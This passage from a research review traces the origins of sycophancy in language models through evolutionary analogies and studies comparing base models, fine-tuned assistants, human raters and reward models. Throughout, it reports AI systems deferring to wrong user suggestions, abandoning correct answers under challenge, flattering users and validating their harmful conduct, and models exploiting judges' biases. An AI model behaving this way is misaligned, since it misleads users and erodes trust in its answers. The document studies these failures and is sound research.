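Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, applies the replicator equation directly to preference training. Model instances from two populations meet in pairs, and each gives either an aligned answer, which fits the prompt's intention and human values, or a misaligned one. If exactly one answer is aligned, the judge chooses it, apart from a small rate of error. If both answers are aligned or both are misaligned, the judge may still favour one model, perhaps for its style. A model's payoff is its chance of being chosen. If the judge favours neither model, both populations end up aligned. Mattsson concludes that a judge who strongly favours one model will train the other to be misaligned.

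Suppose the judge errs 10% of the time, but picks the disfavoured model only 5% of the time when both answers are aligned. That model does better by giving misaligned answers and relying on the judge's errors. However, the two populations settle where Mattsson says they do only if the favouritism is weaker between two misaligned answers. If it is just as strong, the favoured model also gains by becoming misaligned, since it then wins 95% of the time instead of 90%. The other model then does best by returning to alignment, and the populations cycle. The published condition requires strong favouritism in both cases, which produces this cycle with these payoffs.

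This bias is also a preference for a particular model, whereas sensory bias would be a preference for a kind of answer. The same game can represent a preference for agreement through the judge's error rate. If the judge is otherwise even-handed, both populations end up misaligned once the judge chooses the agreeable falsehood over the truth more than half the time. Below that point, accuracy wins. The threshold matters less for flattery, because two answers can be equally accurate while only one of them contains praise. Mattsson observes that a comparison between two correct answers can't reinforce correctness, so it must reinforce something else, such as brevity or an authoritative tone. Even a slight preference for praise would then be enough to reinforce flattery.

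### Breeders who can inspect the animal

Developers can examine a model, test it and change the training, and nothing in natural selection does that. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use this difference against Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three minimal conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in reproductive success, and heredity. But they point out that dog breeding meets them too and has produced plenty of docile animals. They therefore regard AI development as domestication, in which people with foresight decide what gets copied.

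Boudry and Friederich also object to the talk of manipulation that the judge mapping invites. They find it gratuitous to say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing irresistibly cute dogs, because the breeders' liking for floppy ears already explains the result. By the same reasoning, it adds nothing to say that a flattering answer "exploits" a rater. This is a fair objection to the word but not to the mechanism, since the breeders' liking for floppy ears is itself a preexisting bias and the dogs changed to fit it.

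Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without such control. They think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring, partly because users, hobbyists and competitors also select among AI systems, and platforms may select for engagement after a company has selected for docility. They also ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that having many selectors just means having many breeders, as most crops and dogs have had, and that manipulation in this sense is the familiar problem of addiction. The two sides are not far apart on sycophancy, which Boudry also says companies, regulators and consumers currently push AI systems towards.

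The breeding comparison improves on the natural one by including selectors who have aims. Darwin separated methodical selection, where a breeder aims at a trait, from unconscious selection, where people merely keep the animals they like. Preference training can involve both, since developers aim at helpfulness while raters unintentionally favour agreement. Unlike frogs, developers can notice the result and change the criteria. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* blames the training objective when a model validates a user's delusions, because developers also want users to enjoy the conversation.

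### Consumers and mates

A rater also has no descendants in the training process, whereas a female's choice affects her offspring, who may carry both her preference and the father's display. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates this difference with women who prefer "cads". Such men may be bad partners, but their sons may also sleep around and spread their mothers' genes widely, so the preference can persist even though it harms the women who have it. A consumer who likes one AI model buys the next version, and in that sense the model reproduces. The post argues that this pushes models towards usefulness and sycophancy, with nothing comparable to the incentive that favours cads. It makes an exception for military buyers, who may select for obedience in systems meant to kill.

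The cads example resembles Fisher's process. Consumers have no sons who inherit the traits they choose, so the argument is a good reason not to expect that kind of runaway. It gives much less reason to rule out exploitation of a sensory bias, which needs only a preference that already exists for some other reason. A satisfied customer may still be worse off, as the experiments on sycophantic advice suggest. Because raters and consumers don't pass on their tastes through the models they choose, natural selection won't remove tastes that lead to bad choices. People would have to learn to choose better, or developers would have to change whose judgments count.

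### What would support each mapping?

Finding sycophancy in a base model doesn't show which mapping is right, because judges can only select tendencies that the model sometimes displays. A better experiment would be to train each of several base models with each of several groups of judges. Researchers would first measure how strongly each group favours agreement or praise, using answers matched for length and accuracy. If the groups with the strongest preference produced the most sycophantic assistants from every base model, that would support the judge mapping. If the results depended mainly on the base model, the model mapping would look more plausible.

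The case for treating the judge as the receiver would be stronger still if people who had never used an assistant already preferred answers that agree with them, since regular users may have learned to like what assistants give them. Basolo similarly required that the preference be older than the trait. If judges favor agreement because they scrutinize agreeable answers less, requiring them to check every answer equally carefully should shrink its advantage.

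The strongest evidence for the model mapping would be an increase in sycophancy under feedback that doesn't favor it. Researchers would have to make sure that answers agreeing with the user got no more reward than answers correcting the user, even by accident. If the user's hints are usually right, even a perfectly fair judge will reward agreement more. If sycophancy still grew without that difference in reward, and grew more in some base models than in others, the judges' preferences couldn't explain it.

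## Is sycophancy in the model before preference training?

If a tendency to agree with users came before preference training, the base model should already show it. Several groups have compared base models with the assistants made from them, and some also tested checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), but the published results conflict.

### The early results

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on questions in which a user describes their background, states an opinion and asks for the model's view. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and preference training neither increased nor removed this tendency. Perez's team was not surprised, since internet text contains many discussions between people who share the same views. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's base PaLM models with 62 billion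 parameters or more, and instruction tuning increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist put some of Perez's questions to OpenAI's base models that year, the models showed little or no tendency to agree with the user. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly did. Yao and colleagues start from these conflicting results.

Newer base models behave more like Perez's. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the base models of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 on Perez's questions. All three sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to between 80% and 92%, and the finished assistants reached 92% to 94%.

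Opinion questions are an awkward test of sycophancy in a base model, though. A base model predicts how a text continues, and a text that opens with someone explaining their politics is likely to continue with the same politics. The model may not be treating the answer as a second person's view. Questions with a correct answer are better, because researchers can first check that the model gets them right and then test whether a wrong suggestion changes its answer.

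### Push, lead and flip

Yao and colleagues ran this test on 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the versions trained from it. The base models were OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 has two lineages because both Meta and the makers of Tülu 3 built an assistant on it. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering school and university subjects, science, common misconceptions and general knowledge. Each question appeared once on its own and then below each of 40 sentences that named one of the options. Each sentence had two versions, one naming the right option and one naming a wrong option, which makes 81 prompts per question.

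The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option's letter and calculated two quantities:

lead = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead on the bare question − lead with the suggestion added

A flip happens when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original lead.

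Suppose, with invented numbers, that the options for the shopkeeper's discount include B, 40%, and C, 36%, which is correct. On the bare question, a base model gives C a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.15, so C's lead over B is log(0.60/0.15) = 1.39. Adding "I think the answer is B" above the question lowers C to 0.35 and raises B to 0.45. C's lead falls by 1.64 to −0.25, and the model's answer flips to B. An assistant made from this model might start with 0.96 on C and 0.01 on B, a lead of 4.56. The same drop of 1.64 would leave C at about 0.93 and B at about 0.05, so the assistant would still answer correctly. Someone counting flips would call the assistant more resistant, although the suggestion reduced C's lead by the same amount in both models.

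Something similar happened in the real data. Later training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, depending on the lineage and the question set, while accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four sets. The assistants flipped less often than their base models when a suggestion appeared above the question, but the suggestion pushed them no less. Yao and colleagues therefore compared models on questions where their leads were similar.

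De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested 56 models from six families on questions with two options. On identical items, suggestions flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the assistants'. The assistants had much larger leads. The researchers detected no difference between base models and assistants in how far a suggestion moved them, relative to the usual spread of each model's leads. Some of the smallest assistants were easier to flip than their base models.

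### Deference and the ranking of sources

All the base models in Yao and colleagues' experiment moved towards the suggested option, and how far they moved depended on who suggested it. The researchers checked ten comparisons between sentences. For example, a professor's statement should have a larger effect than that of a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insists should have a larger effect than one who says the answer might be B. The same sentence had the larger effect on both the base model and its assistant in 196 of 200 cases, which covered the ten comparisons across five lineages and four question sets.

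That number is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because two of the five lineages share a base model and most of the ten comparisons are between sentences that are far apart. Yao and colleagues note that later training reordered the middle of the ranking.

Mentioning an option without endorsing it also had a large effect. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced between half and all of the push of a professor's statement. Ron raised a similar problem about the energy that three added chucks give a frog's call. Compared with a bare mention, the unreliable stranger added almost nothing in the base models. A professor or the user added about one unit of push, enough to multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 2.7, so base models do defer, but modestly.

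Training then increased the extra effect of an opinion over a bare mention in some lineages. In the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants, a professor's or user's opinion added two to four log-odds units more than a bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. In both Llama lineages, the difference stayed roughly where it had been in the base model.

Responding to claims like these helps a base model predict text, because in ordinary text an answer that a professor has just given is more likely to be the one that follows. The response could therefore be a by-product of learning to predict text, as an attraction to orange mates could be a by-product of finding fruit. But a user's insistence moved the model more than a professor's plain statement did, even though professors and strangers moved it less when they insisted. This fits less well with the idea that the model simply weighs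 evidence.

### A conflicting count

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, got almost the opposite result from many of the same models. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and worked examples with wrong answers. They counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one the cue pointed to. The Llama 3.1 base model did this 11 times, and the assistant trained from it did so about 5,950 times. In Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo-2, the base model's count was also below 4% of the assistant's. Only the Qwen2.5 base model switched often, and it did so more often than its assistant. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the susceptibility comes largely from training after pretraining.

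Yao and colleagues regard this result as compatible with theirs, because Gupta's team counted flips and Yao's team measured push. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Assistants have larger leads, so an equal push should flip them less often. It did in Yao's data, but Gupta's assistants flipped far more often.

The choice of cues probably accounts for some of the difference. Only one of the seven was a user's suggestion, and another was a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, which the OLMo-2 assistant followed about 99% of the time. The prompts may also matter, because Gupta and colleagues gave base models and assistants the same text, whereas De Marez and colleagues used a plain format for base models and a chat format for assistants. But Yao and colleagues tried both formats and found that the choice neither created nor removed the behaviour. Raw counts also depend on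 how many questions a model first got right, although this can't explain the rise in OLMo-2, where the share of known answers that flipped went from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Running both groups' suggestion prompts on the same questions, at matched leads, would help settle this.

Gupta and colleagues also found a trace of deference in the base models' internal activity. They took questions on which the assistant had either given way or held firm, and tested how well the base model's activity distinguished the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.70 when the prompt contained a user's suggestion and 0.54 for the same questions without it. For the other cues, the difference averaged only 0.03. The base model's internal response to a user's suggestion therefore partly predicts whether the assistant will give way, even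 where the base model's own answer rarely changes.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They prompted OLMo 3 to write as a sycophantic character and as its opposite, and took the difference in internal activity between the two. A usable difference appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding it to the finished assistant still made the assistant more sycophantic. This shows that a base model can portray a flatterer very early in pretraining. But a base model can portray many kinds of characters it has read about, so the result is little evidence of how it behaves when nobody asks it to play one.

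### Capitulation in conversation

To measure capitulation, Yao and colleagues let the model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The OLMo-2 base model stopped giving a letter after this reply, which left three base models to measure. These mostly kept their answers, and they almost never gave way on the questions where their leads were largest. Only Qwen2.5 dropped more than a fifth of its correct answers in any group of questions, and it did so only in the two groups where it was least certain.

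Every assistant gave way more often than its base model at every level of certainty. On loosely held answers, the released assistants gave way more than half the time, and Llama's nearly always. Even where their leads were largest, they dropped between 6% and 52% of correct answers. The change had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave way most, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, capitulation rose at every stage. (Blank and colleagues, in another 2026 study, found that it grew mainly during preference training.)

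An objection that named another answer had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the fine-tuned and released models switched to B between 61% and 100% of the time. OLMo-2 switched on every one of its firmest answers, at all three stages after pretraining. The base models no longer all held steady. Llama's base model switched on about half the questions, however large its first answer's lead, while Mistral's kept its firmest answers.

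This difference between a bare objection and a named alternative may explain why other groups have found capitulation in base models. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and wrote the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagreed, expressed doubt or made a neutral remark. Comparing the responses showed how many verdicts changed because of the disagreement. In most lineages, both deference and capitulation appeared before any post-training.

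Huang and Cai's questions had only two possible answers, so doubting one suggests the other. Yao and colleagues' base models also resisted bare objections less well on the question set with two options. Yang and colleagues used stronger challenges, which escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. The Llama 3.1 base model, which had largely withstood a bare "Are you sure?", switched from correct answers to wrong ones 59% of the time under these challenges. Some apparent capitulation in base models may therefore be deference to a claim that happens to come in the second message.

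The explanation doesn't account for everything. A verdict that the researchers wrote for the model may have little influence on its later answers. At the end of OLMo 3's first stage of pretraining, 46% of the planted verdicts changed after a neutral remark. Yang's team used other language models to judge free-text answers, and base models' answers are often malformed. Still, all three experiments are consistent with base models adopting a specific alternative much more readily than they change their answers in response to doubt alone.

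*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) probably does not belong in the comparison, because its figures most likely describe finished assistants. Yao and colleagues cite it as finding that small base models abandon correct answers about half the time under a bare challenge, and it does report rates of 40.7% for Gemma 3 and 51.7% for Llama 3.2. But "Base" in its tables means the model before the researchers altered its internal activity. The sample replies also include "You are correct to question me! My apologies", which sounds like a chat assistant rather than raw text prediction.

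Huang and Cai add that models with similar overall rates of giving way can do so on quite different questions. They tried to predict which verdicts each finished assistant would abandon under pressure, beyond what could be predicted from its behaviour without pressure. For one Tülu 3 assistant, using the checkpoint from its own preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a different assistant built on the same base model removed 19%, and base models generally helped little. A base model's tendency to give way may indicate that assistants built on it will too, but it is a poor guide to which verdicts they will abandon.

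### Praise and validation

The experiments that record only a single letter or verdict can't detect flattery, because a model could pick the right option and still call the user's question brilliant.

Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring praise. They gave models requests for personal advice. Some were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, written by users the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another language model scored the replies for validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the user's framing of the problem without challenge.

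The base models already accepted the user's framing at a high rate, and later training changed this little. Validation and indirectness rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three model families. The average score across these measures was 41–53% in the base models and 75–84% after fine-tuning. Preference training then lowered the average slightly in two families and raised it by four points in the third.

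These results suggest that models accept the user's premises early in training and become warm later. One would also expect a system trained to continue a text to go along with its premises. But emotional validation is only part of flattery, and nobody counted compliments on the user's intelligence or work. Validation may also be entirely appropriate when someone is in distress, even if they caused the trouble themselves. The prompts also changed between stages, from a plain question and answer for base models to a chat format for the rest, so some of the jump could come from the format.

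Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had checkpoints from OLMo 3's pretraining write as a sycophantic character and classified the text. Emotional validation was rare at every checkpoint they examined, although their prompts may have favoured other kinds of sycophancy. A more direct test would be to give a base model a mediocre poem and have it continue two reviews, one addressed to the poet and one to a stranger. If the model praised the poem more to the poet, and the difference was larger than it is for human reviewers, that would be evidence of a preexisting tendency to flatter.

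### Base models that have read chatbots

When a recent base model agrees with users, it may be imitating earlier assistants. People have been posting conversations with ChatGPT online since its release in November 2022, and developers collect much of their pretraining text from the web. Some also add text that existing assistants wrote or selected. If preference training made one model agreeable, a later model could therefore learn the habit from its pretraining text, before receiving any feedback itself. The same problem arose with platyfish, because the females' liking for swords could be left over from ancestors that had them.

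Several results fit this worry. Qwen2.5 was the only base model that often gave way in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, and its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but could not test it. Huang and Cai found that when OLMo 3's developers added instruction data late in pretraining, the share of verdicts that changed because the user disagreed jumped from 24% to 59% within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus, another open model, this share stayed low through pretraining and rose only at supervised fine-tuning, from 10% to 27%, even though the pretraining text included some instruction-style material.

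Other evidence suggests that chatbot text isn't the only source of sycophancy. Perez's and Wei's models predate ChatGPT, yet their teams reported agreement with users in the pretrained versions. K2-Horizon, one of the models Huang and Cai followed, was already sycophantic at its first available checkpoint and showed no clear trend afterwards. That could mean human text is enough to produce sycophancy, or that the training mixture included assistant-written text from the start.

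The same problem affects supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuned checkpoints had at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training, on all three tests and in all three model families. They concluded that preference training is probably not the main cause. But they acknowledge that a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples was written by frontier models that had already been through preference training. If those examples contain about as much agreement as judges reward, more preference training will add little, even if judges' preferences caused the sycophancy in the models that wrote them.

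Biologists dealt with the platyfish problem by testing *Priapella*, which had branched off earlier. The equivalent would be a base model trained only on text from before November 2022. Researchers could train a second model by the same recipe on recent text, then measure how much more each model's answers shift when a user claims something than when the prompt merely mentions it. If the model trained on older text deferred just as much, inheritance from chatbots would not be needed to explain the deference.

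### Applying Basolo's criteria

Evidence from base models bears on Basolo's four criteria differently depending on who the receiver is. If the judges are the receivers, the assistant's sycophancy is the trait, and finding it fully formed in the base model would be evidence against the trait being new. If the model is the receiver, an agreeable tendency in the base model is the older bias that the theory requires.

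Basolo allowed the ancestor to have a primitive version of the trait, so a tendency that is weak in the base model and becomes strong in the assistant can satisfy both readings. The table applies the third and fourth criteria to the model's own tendency.

| Criterion | Deference | Capitulation | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judges choose answers by the trait | Supported for agreement with stated views | Open | Open |
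| 2. The strong habit is new | Met in three of Yao and colleagues' five lineages | Met for a bare objection; doubtful when the user names an answer | Probably met for emotional validation |
| 3. The tendency is older than preference training | Met, though perhaps inherited from earlier assistants | Not met in base models for a bare objection; disputed for a named answer | Not shown |
| 4. The older tendency matches the later habit | Met for the broad ranking of sources | Unclear | Unknown |

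The first criterion depends on the judges. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. This supports the entry for deference.

Deference comes closest to meeting all four criteria. The base models already responded to a user's claim, and they ranked sources in much the same order as the assistants trained from them. Later training greatly widened the differences between sources in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but did little to widen them in the two Llama lineages. The main reasons for caution are Gupta and colleagues' low counts and the possibility that the tendency came from chatbot text.

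If the older bias has to be present in the base model, giving in to a bare objection fails the third criterion. The fine-tuned checkpoints already gave in before their own preference training, so the habit was older in that limited sense, but the example answers used in fine-tuning may have introduced it. For flattery, the evidence on validation suggests that it appeared late, but the third and fourth criteria can't be judged without a measurement of undue praise.

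A late appearance of sycophancy would be consistent with the judge mapping. The sword was also a new trait in swordtails, and the theory requires only that the females' preference was older. Capitulation and flattery could likewise have spread because they suited a taste that people had before they rated any answers, but the evidence for that taste has to come from the judges.

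## Do the judges favour flattery too?

A judge can have a preference that nobody intended. When an animal or a neural network learns to tell one thing from another, the learning also affects how it responds to things it has never encountered. Some of these can attract it more than anything in its training, which biologists call a hidden preference. They developed the idea with small neural networks, so it may also apply to reward models, which are much larger networks trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

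### How a recogniser comes to prefer something new

Darwin assumed that females of many species have a sense of beauty, but never explained where it came from. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) proposed that any mechanism for recognising signals will have biases, and that these may be enough to explain exaggerated ornaments. Their evidence came from a small neural network that simulated a female bird. Its input represented a male with a tail of a certain length, and the strength of its output represented the female's response (India Environment Portal, *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*).

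The network starts with connections of random strength, so its first responses are arbitrary. The researchers then make small random changes to the connections and keep the changes that help the network respond to long tails and ignore short ones, much as natural selection would. Once it does this reliably, they stop changing it and test it on new patterns. It responds more strongly to some of these than to the long tails it was trained on.

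This can happen because training only tests responses to patterns in the training set, so it doesn't penalise a strong response to a tail twice as long if no such tail appeared there. If the network adds up activity in the places where long and short tails differ, a new pattern that causes more activity there will get a stronger response. Two networks trained on the same target can also develop different hidden preferences, depending on how each encodes it.

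Live animals do something similar. *Processing Bias* (Renoult and Mendelson, 2019) gives the example of a rat that learns to choose a rectangle with sides in the ratio 4:3 over a square. In later tests, the rat prefers a more elongated 3:2 rectangle to the 4:3 one. Psychologists call this peak shift because the strongest response moves away from the rejected example.

A classic explanation goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Spence in 1937. The animal generalises from both examples, so a new shape gains from its resemblance to the rewarded one and loses from its resemblance to the rejected one. Suppose that resemblance falls off along a bell curve, exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between the two side ratios divided by one third. The net response is then:

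| Shape | Resemblance to the 4:3 rectangle | Resemblance to the square | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.61 | 1.00 | −0.39 |
| 4:3 rectangle | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 3:2 rectangle | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 5:3 rectangle | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The 3:2 rectangle gets the strongest response because it looks much less like the square and only slightly less like the 4:3 rectangle. The response falls at 5:3, so peak shift favours only limited exaggeration.

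Chickens trained to pick out the average woman's face from a range of male and female faces responded most to a face that was more feminine than average, which was also the face people rated most beautiful. Chickens gain nothing from judging human fertility, so learning to tell male and female faces apart was apparently enough to produce this response. By the same logic, if preferred answers in the training pairs are usually a little warmer than rejected ones, a reward model might give its highest score to an answer warmer than any in the pairs.

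However, the preferences these simulated networks develop depend heavily on how researchers present the patterns. In 1994 Enquist and Arak reported that a network which had to recognise a pattern from different angles came to favour symmetry. Bullock and Cliff repeated the simulation in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*. Their network had to distinguish a small coloured pattern from a white, a black and a random one, with each pattern shown in nine positions and four orientations a quarter turn apart. The program alternated between improving the network and improving the pattern. Bright, symmetrical patterns evolved, as they had for Enquist and Arak.

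Bullock and Cliff then showed the patterns at sixteen orientations instead of four, and the patterns became much more uniform, tending towards a single bold colour. The result was the same when they started from perfectly symmetrical patterns. The apparent preference for complex symmetry was a preference for uniformity, and the structure had come from showing the patterns only at quarter turns.

Other critics objected that these networks are too simple to represent an animal's senses. Defenders replied that the simplicity helps their case, since a larger network with more connections should have more unexpected preferences. That is a good argument that hidden preferences exist, but it doesn't help anyone predict which ones a given network will have. In Fuller's simulations, selecting networks for their food choices barely changed their mate choices. Researchers therefore need to measure whether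 reward models favour flattery.

### A liking for what is easy to process

Renoult and Mendelson propose another source of preference, which they call processing bias. On their account, animals like what their brains can process accurately or with little effort. The brain makes few errors when it processes a high-contrast pattern, and it needs less neural activity to encode a regular one. Pleasure helps the brain monitor how well it is processing.

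Much of Renoult and Mendelson's evidence comes from people. Readers trust a text more, and are more willing to follow its instructions, when the type is easy to see against the page. People also come to like a melody just by hearing it again, at least at first. In one study, a measure of how few simulated neurons a woman's face would activate explained up to 17% of the variation in how attractive men found it. Renoult and Mendelson caution that smooth skin could produce the same correlation because it indicates youth and health. Familiar things may also be pleasant because they are less likely to be dangerous, which would make the preference useful in itself.

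Processing bias suggests that judges of text will like familiar wording. They may also favour agreement, because a reply that repeats the shopkeeper's 40% is easier to take in than one that explains why the figure is wrong. Peak shift might have the opposite effect, making judges prefer answers more extreme than the usual ones. Renoult and Mendelson see less of a conflict between the two biases, because they regard the exaggerated rectangle as the clearest example of its category.

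### What do human raters prefer?

The best-known evidence about raters comes from an early generation of assistants. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset that recorded which answer a person preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, concision and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held equal.

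Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the judges preferred, but its effect was small. No feature changed the probability that they preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it. The features included empathy, friendliness and politeness but not undue praise, so the analysis suggests that the judges leaned towards agreement but doesn't show whether they favoured flattery.

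Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people prefer truth or agreement. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and had a model write two replies to a user who held each one. One reply explained why the user was wrong. The other agreed with the user, and was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, judged each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

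The crowd-workers were judging a reply to somebody else, so they had no particular reason to like agreement with the user unless they shared the misconception. When they chose the false reply, it had probably just convinced them. Such a failure to notice errors would need a different remedy from a taste for being agreed with.

The closest test of a taste for flattery is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. It reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people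 discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* adds that the researchers had told the critical model to stay polite, so rudeness is unlikely to explain the results.

Participants rated the quality of the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher, or roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. In the first and third experiments they were also 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. They often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. A rater with this taste would therefore reward undue validation, believing it to be good advice.

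In the first experiment, the researchers gave some replies a warm, human tone and others a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no detectable effect on the quality ratings, so people seem to have responded to approval of their conduct rather than to friendliness. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. This raised the ratings overall, but participants preferred affirming replies whether they thought a person or an AI had written them, so the preference isn't specific to chatbots. The researchers also found no sign that participants' traits, including how much they used AI, changed the size of the preference, which is modest evidence that it predates people's experience with AI assistants.

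The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for validation. This ambiguity matters less for preference training than for psychology, because training depends only on which of two answers the judge favours. But each participant saw only one kind of reply, and a gap between average ratings doesn't directly show how often a rater would pick the affirming reply. The experiments also didn't test praise for a poem or a price list.

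### Tired raters and familiar wording

Raters' working conditions may also affect what they reward. Water mites respond more to a courtship display when they are hungry, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained strain may likewise change raters' preferences. The paper is particularly concerned with replies that offer strong emotional validation early on. As an invented example, suppose rested raters choose the more validating of two equally good replies half the time and strained raters choose it 60% of the time. If each group supplies half the judgments, the validating reply wins 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gives it a lead of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points.

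Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would only measure the 55% more precisely. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem if they all work under the same strain. The idea that strain makes raters favour validation is still only a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with much less from people who compare ordinary answers. A simple test would be to give the same raters matched pairs at the start and end of a shift and see whether validation wins more often at the end.

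A preference for familiar wording has more support. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research finding that human preference data favours familiar text, a tendency known as typicality bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) treats this bias as a root cause of the sameness of assistants' writing, and cites a finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety while DPO reduces it. Processing bias would lead us to expect this. Still, text to which a model assigns very low probability is often incoherent, so a preference for predictable text is partly a preference for text that makes sense.

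Raters also have preferences about the form of an answer. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that they strongly preferred longer answers and answers with lists, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed that people are more likely to believe assertive statements. Stock compliments are familiar and confident, and they make an answer longer, so all these preferences could favour them even among raters who don't care for compliments.

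### What do reward models prefer?

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred persuasive agreement to a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' set. The bare corrections could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", so this result may mostly reflect low scores for unhelpful answers. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

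Training against these scores had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues measured whether an assistant gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, which was the closest their tests came to measuring flattery. This tendency increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but it was already present at the start. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced some other forms of sycophancy, including deference to a user's suggested answer.

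Newer reward models still favour agreement. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with several possible answers. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. An ideal judge would still score the right answer highest, whatever the user suggested.

| Reward model | Built on | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
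|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa v3 | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork | Qwen3, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |

Some of the apparent agreement with wrong suggestions in the second-to-last column may be instability when the prompt changes. Every reward model had already chosen the right answer when there was no suggestion, so adding the user's suggestion of that same answer should have changed nothing. Yet the last column shows that the Skywork model built on Llama switched away from the right answer 11% of the time. A prompt that merely mentioned an option would have helped to separate agreement from instability, as it did in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Shapira and colleagues' measurement of reward tilt adds the size of the agreeing answer's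 lead, which these percentages don't show.

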